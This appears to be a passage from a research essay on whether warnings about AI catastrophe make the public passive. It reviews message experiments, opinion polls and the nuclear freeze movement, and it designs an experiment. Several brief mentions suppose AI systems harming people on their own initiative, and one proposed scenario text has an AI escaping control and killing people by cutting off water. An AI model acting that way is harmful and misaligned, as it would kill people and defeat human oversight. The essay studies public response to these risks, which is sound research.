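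The nuclear freeze movement is a strong counterexample to the claim that catastrophe scenarios make people passive. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Doctors toured the country describing what a single bomb would do to their audience's city. In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, and in June up to a million people marched in New York. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting the freeze in 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

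The nuclear freeze movement's message was terrifying, but it also gave people something to do. They could attend a town meeting and vote for a proposal that took one sentence to explain, so fear brought them into existing institutions. The freeze never became policy, and historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to the 1987 US–Soviet treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The movement is therefore better evidence that frightened people can organise than that their efforts worked.

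### Whether a scenario is true and what it does to people

If an AI scenario makes people feel helpless, that is not evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A patient might give up after a scan shows that he has cancer. His despair is a good reason for the doctor to explain the treatment better, but it does not mean that the scan was wrong. Equally, a scenario that inspires an admirable campaign could be a false alarm.

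In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, the security analyst James Lewis writes that people who warn of extinction are wrong and that the question is why they say it. His list of failed predictions includes one that a pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time. He counts 7 million deaths from Covid, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so that forecast was less wrong than he suggests.

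A catastrophe scenario can make the catastrophe more likely if it leads people who could reduce the danger to give up. Experiments on fear can therefore help predict how society will respond to a risk, and so how large the risk will eventually be. But they cannot replace tests of what the AI can do. They are most useful for deciding how to describe a danger that other evidence supports.

### Giving up on public bodies, or trusting them too much

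Existing institutions depend on people using them. A court cannot hear a claim that nobody files, and an attorney general learns about many harms through complaints. If people assume that officials can't control AI, they may stop complaining, voting on the issue or reporting what they see at work. Officials then learn about fewer problems and do less, which appears to confirm the public's assumption.

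External efficacy, political scientists' term for the belief that government responds to people like oneself, resembles response efficacy. In a 1985 analysis of interviews with the same Americans over several years, Steven Finkel found that people with more of this belief took part in elections more, and that taking part also strengthened the belief. This makes a cycle of withdrawal plausible but also suggests that small successes could reverse it.

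CSIS's essay suggests that Americans believe stories of AI doom partly because the 2008 financial crisis and failed wars had already weakened their faith that democracies can manage change. If so, a survey that found both fear of AI and distrust of government would not show which came first. To test whether fear reduces trust, an experiment would have to frighten people about AI and then measure their trust in government.

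Reassurance has dangers too, because people who believe a problem is under control have little reason to demand reform. In 1959, 64% of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem, but by 1964 only 16% did, according to the historian Paul Boyer. The treaty of 1963 had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which removed the most visible sign of danger. But the superpowers went on testing underground, and by the mid-1980s the world had about twice as many nuclear warheads as in 1963. The treaty was probably only part of the reason for the change in opinion, since Vietnam and the civil rights movement also took people's attention. The White House accord on AI could reassure people in a similar way if they assume that someone can enforce it.

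## Experiments with messages about AI catastrophe

Since 2024, researchers have tested messages about AI, as well as about smoking, climate change and nuclear war. They have mostly measured how worried people become and which policies people support, rather than their sense of agency.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

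One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

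The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms did drop by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Even people who had just read about extinction thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

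This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not make a person worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and newsrooms, which have to divide limited time among issues, because a participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten without choosing between them.

Hoes and Gilardi did not measure sense of agency. They asked some participants whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. This was their closest measure of civic action, but their article does not report the answers.

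### Fearful and hopeful articles

An experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford dealt more closely with agency. The student wrote three articles, each explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful version covered only the danger, the hopeful version emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of the three articles or a control group.

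The fearful article raised people's estimate of the risk most. The share who called the risk of extinction "extremely high" rose from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. Support was greater among people who were more afraid and among those who believed more strongly that regulation would work, and the hopeful article strengthened that belief more. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

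Readers of both the fearful article and the hopeful one were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks. If the agency claim were right, one would expect the opposite, at least after the fearful article. But these were only intentions, and the student used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. She also acknowledged testing many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

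Her question about whether regulation would be effective covers part of response efficacy, but not whether participants thought they could help bring about regulation. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a smaller pilot with 100 people in which short explanations of AI risk increased both concern and support for regulation.

### Extinction against jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

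Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method yields only relative scores, so there is no effect size to compare with those from the other experiments. The survey also had no control group that read no message. The extinction message could therefore rank last and still move people to act.

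The ranking also cannot isolate the effect of abstractness. Unlike extinction, losing a job is familiar, widely expected and survivable, and any of these differences might explain why people preferred to act on it. The result for weapons suggests that abstractness matters, because weapons could also kill millions but people can picture them. However, Trippenbach and colleagues think that news about global security probably raised that score. The wording of individual messages also mattered, since one odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.

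The paper attributes the weakness of extinction messages partly to people's avoidance of reminders of death and partly to their difficulty engaging with dangers unconnected to their own experience. It acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI, but it does report Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the international summit that followed, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported Adam Raine's suicide. Search data are volatile, but the timing fits the idea that an identifiable victim leads people to think about what public authorities could do.

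Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure sense of agency either, but their focus groups give some reason to doubt that concrete messages would restore it. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, yet they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

### A public lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the argument of the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and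 after the event.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

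People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and there was no comparison group. Although the survey was anonymous, some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who was one of the paper's two authors.

The survey had no question about agency, and a higher estimate of risk does not measure it. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so someone could answer 95% and still be quite sure that the public will interfere. The rise in support for making the problem a global priority suggests that the audience had not given up, but people might also express such support for a cause they consider hopeless.

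### Writing a story about one's own life

The most careful work on making distant dangers feel close is *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, not AI risk. It used AI only as a writing tool to help people imagine their own lives if one of these events happened.

Each participant first filled in a form about their circumstances. The system then worked in four steps:

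- One component wrote the start of a story that fitted the participant's life.
- Another predicted how the event would affect that person.
- A third combined the two into a plot.
- The last suggested how to continue whenever the participant paused, and the participant could accept or ignore the suggestion.

In the science experiment, which had 1,007 participants, the story was about a 14-month wait for a specialist after the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the satellite experiment, which had 894 participants, it was about an attack that disrupted ordinary life. Participants wrote for six or seven minutes.

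Ashkinaze and colleagues used two comparison groups in each experiment. The first read a ready-made story, which for science funding was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, and for satellites was a NATO workshop's scenario about the everyday effects of an attack. The second used the same software to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about policy and about how relevant and imaginable the issue felt, which measured psychological closeness.

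| Outcome | Comparison group | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Read a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Psychological closeness | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Read a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Effects are measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.36 means the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the ready-made one.

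The stories increased closeness to the two subjects by almost the same amount, but their effects on attitudes differed. People who wrote about their own delayed treatment felt much closer to science funding than those who wrote about celebrities, but they did not reliably support it more. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity over the previous two years. Among participants who knew little about science funding, the personal story shifted attitudes by 0.32 compared with the ready-made story. Among the rest, the effect was close to zero. The experiments did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, vivid stories about AI catastrophe will probably change fewer minds now than they would have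 before the subject was widely covered.

Both ready-made stories were concrete, so the experiments compared a story about oneself with a story about other people, not concrete messages with abstract ones. In the science experiment, the stories also differed in mood, since one described a cure and the other a delay. The satellite experiment is the cleaner comparison because both of its stories described an attack.

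The only measure of agency was how much control participants felt over the story. This barely correlated with their policy attitudes (0.04) and correlated only weakly with closeness (0.10). Control over a story is also very different from influence over a government, so the questions about voting are more relevant. People who wrote about a satellite attack were 0.41 standard deviations more willing to oppose politicians who would cut satellite security than people given the ready-made story. That suggests they thought a vote might count, though some people vote out of duty regardless of what they expect it to achieve.

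Participants' complaints show that concrete stories can seem implausible or leave readers unsure what policy could do. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science experiment, some people found the 14-month wait the most effective detail and others found it the least believable. About 13% of the complaints in that experiment came from people who had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. Some participants in the satellite experiment said the story never explained how a policy could have prevented the attack.

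All of these answers came immediately after the writing task. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) suggests that behaviour may be harder to change. In that preregistered experiment, American parents read personalised, AI-written letters about climate change. The letters increased emotional engagement but did not consistently change what the parents did. Parents read about two contrasting futures, and the contrast may have made the better one seem less achievable.

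### After the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Millions of people encountered an abstract risk scenario in the same week.

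No known poll measured helplessness or fatalism about AI before and after that week, but later polls asked about related matters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but many wanted to slow it down, and more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. People who demand this presumably think the outcome is still open, though they may doubt that anyone will listen to them.

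The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes one man who did sound helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is only one person, and he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, which is a more concrete danger than extinction.

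Two earlier surveys could serve as baselines. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web. That measure is close to response efficacy, and low confidence was already common months before Coxon resigned. In 2025, most Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives, according to Pew's *AI in Americans’ lives*. That question is about personal choice, and someone who feels powerless over whether an employer or phone company uses AI on them could still believe in voting.

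In other polls, loss of agency means dependence on machines rather than loss of political influence. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 55% of adults were not confident that people would go on thinking critically as AI spread. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, compared with 33% who saw a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

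Comparing such polls would not reveal a trend, because the results depend too much on wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of attitudes to AI. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it. Testing the effect of the September warnings would require asking the same question, with the same possible answers, before and after them.

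Some people responded to the warnings with civic action. Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a letter to Congress that quoted Coxon, began on 10 September and collected 1,577 signatures. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition for federal safety laws, had 29,455 signatures by late October. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* describes two parents approaching a congressman at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. But nobody knows how many people would have signed similar petitions in an ordinary month, and signature counts leave out those who gave up.

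### Abstract and concrete messages compared

Focus groups from the weeks before Coxon's resignation offer a more direct comparison, though a weak one. In July 2026 the polling firm Engagious tested arguments for AI regulation on groups of conservatives and liberals. When the script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, the liberals found catastrophe fairly plausible but the conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) calls the effect sizable and says that many participants were horrified.

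Focus groups are small, members influence one another, and the firm gives no figures for the change. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by adding an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction. One result bears on agency. The real incident made the threat more believable, but some liberals who accepted the danger and supported regulation still doubted it would work, because they expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them badly.

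Together, the studies support using a real event or a familiar setting to make a danger credible and relevant. They give less support to the claim that concreteness changes policy views, since the effect was large for satellites and small for science funding. They don't support the claim that extinction messages make people passive. The Oxford experiment found slight evidence of the opposite, but it measured intentions after a single article. None of these studies compared an abstract and a concrete version of the same AI catastrophe and then asked participants whether they could do anything about it.

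### An experiment that would test agency directly

Such an experiment would need to vary separately how concrete the scenario is and whether it comes with an action people can take. Researchers could randomly assign people to five groups.

| Group | What participants read about AI | What they read about action |
|---|---|---|
| A | Abstract scenario | Nothing |
| B | Abstract scenario | A specific action and evidence that it can work |
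| C | Concrete scenario | Nothing |
| D | Concrete scenario | A specific action and evidence that it can work |
| E | Nothing (an unrelated text) | Nothing |

The abstract text might say that an AI system could escape control and kill a million people. The concrete text would keep the same death toll, probability, source and length, but add a month, a city, how the system shut down the water supply, and what a resident would have noticed first. The passage on action could name a bill, the date of the vote and an official whose office counts phone calls, and describe a case where public pressure changed a rule, such as the Cambridge laboratory ordinance of 1977. Researchers should write several versions of every text so that the result doesn't depend on one clumsy sentence.

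Participants would say how far they agree with statements like these before reading, straight afterwards and a month later:

- I know how to contact the people who make decisions about AI.
- If enough people like me did so, the government would act differently.
- Officials care what people like me think.
- Nothing anyone does will change how AI turns out.

Separate questions would cover how likely and how distant the catastrophe seems, so that researchers could tell fatalism from indifference.

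The experiment should also offer participants a real choice, such as sending a letter to their legislator or giving part of their payment to a campaign. They should be able to argue for or against regulation, because a person who writes to oppose an AI law believes in her own influence as much as one who writes to support it.

If agency falls in group A compared with group E but not in group C, the problem is abstractness. If it falls equally in A and C, catastrophe itself discourages people, however a writer describes it. If group B does better than group A, group A's message needed a remedy. If A and E end up almost the same, the critics are wrong, at least about a single message.

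An experiment needs about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. For a small effect of 0.1, that is roughly 1,570 people per group, or 7,850 across five groups. If a fifth dropped out before the final survey, researchers would have to start with about 9,800, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing whether advice on action helps more after an abstract scenario than after a concrete one would take about twice as many people in each of the four groups that read about AI.

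Since September 2026, almost everyone in group E would already have heard the idea that AI might kill everyone, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more warning on people who have heard many. Researchers could partly allow for this by asking participants beforehand how much they had heard, and by sending some of them a new message every week for several months, which is closer to how people follow the news.
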